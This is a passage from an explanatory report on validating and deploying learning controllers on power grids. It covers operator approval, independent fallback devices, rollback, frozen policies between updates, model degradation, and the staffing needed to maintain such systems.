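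Rejected proposals are useful evidence too, if operators record their reasons. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (2026), Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues showed operators proposed topologies and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into constraints for future searches. Developers can also simulate the rejected actions to check whether the operators were right or too cautious.

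Randomising after approval is another way to reduce the bias. If an operator judges two proposals equally acceptable, the program could choose between them at random and record the probability of each choice. Reweighting the results by those probabilities would then give a fair comparison of the approved options. This is a small amount of live exploration, limited to actions that a person has already checked. It provides no evidence about proposals that operators would never approve.

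Even when a method tests well, a grid operator may use it only for advice. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for choosing which customers to disconnect in an emergency. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. Researchers developed the method after a 2022 storm, when PJM faced 16 transmission outages at once and its usual tools were designed for one failure and one overload at a time. The method passed its tests, but an internal discussion at PJM suggested that staff would still have to verify each plan before sending it to a transmission company.

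### Limited authority with a fallback

The operator can observe how the grid responds to a whole sequence of the controller's decisions only when the controller carries them out itself. The controller should begin with actions whose worst outcome is minor, such as changing the voltage on a few feeders by one tap step. A separate device should take over if a measurement goes outside its permitted range, data stop arriving, or the controller fails to respond.

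This division of work also suits reinforcement learning because, as Malik points out, standard algorithms maximise average reward and provide no firm guarantee against rare catastrophic actions. The fallback should therefore not depend on the learned policy or on the measurements that policy uses, since a single faulty sensor could then disable both.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends full deployment only after developers have tested the monitoring and the rollback (the procedure for returning to the previous policy). On a grid, rollback restores the previous policy within seconds but does not restore customers' supply or reconnect a line that a relay has disconnected. Operators need a separate plan for returning the grid to a secure state, and should test both that plan and the rollback.

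At this stage the rule of three finally applies to the controller itself, because every outage it causes counts as a failure. The result holds only for the actions the controller was allowed to take. Thirty feeder-years of changing voltage settings without a failure would be no evidence that it can safely open lines. Before allowing new actions, the operator would have to repeat the earlier stages for them.

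### Updating the policy

Each update to a learning controller creates a new policy, which undermines the existing evidence that the controller is safe. If an operator updated a transmission controller every three months, the record of operating experience would restart with each update and never exceed three months. Even if no outages occurred in that time, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 12 outages a year.

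The simplest solution is to freeze the policy while it is in service and keep recording its measurements and decisions. Developers use the new data to correct the simulator and train a new version offline. They repeat the same sequence of tests on the new version, run it in shadow mode beside the old one, and submit it for approval. The old version stays available in case the new one performs badly. Where reliability rules require another organisation's approval, the operator may be able to make only a few updates a year.

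When the policy changes, some of the evidence remains valid. A contingency sweep tests the permitted actions on the grid, so it still applies if it covered every combination of actions the new policy might use. Tests of the fallback also remain valid if the fallback is unchanged. Replay results, shadow-mode results and years without an outage apply only to the old policy, so that evidence has to be collected again. Updating a controller that chooses from a short, fully checked list therefore requires much less new evidence than updating one that may take any action.

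If a frozen policy always responds to a situation in the same way, its records will contain no data on what the alternatives would do, just as the operators' records contained none for line A. Developers have to fill these gaps with simulated trials, planned tests or random choices among approved actions.

A frozen policy can also become unsafe over time. Walter and colleagues call this "model degradation" and give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when PJM's weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020. They write that it can be hard to tell when gradual degradation justifies retraining or switching to a backup. An operator could decide beforehand to withdraw the controller's authority if, for instance, its forecasts miss the measured flows by more than 5% for a week. A new line or power station should trigger a fresh contingency sweep even if the forecasts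 still look good.

All this requires permanent staff. Volunteers at PJM developed a model that forecast power exchanges with some neighbouring grids exceptionally well. PJM planned to deploy the model but ended the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain it.
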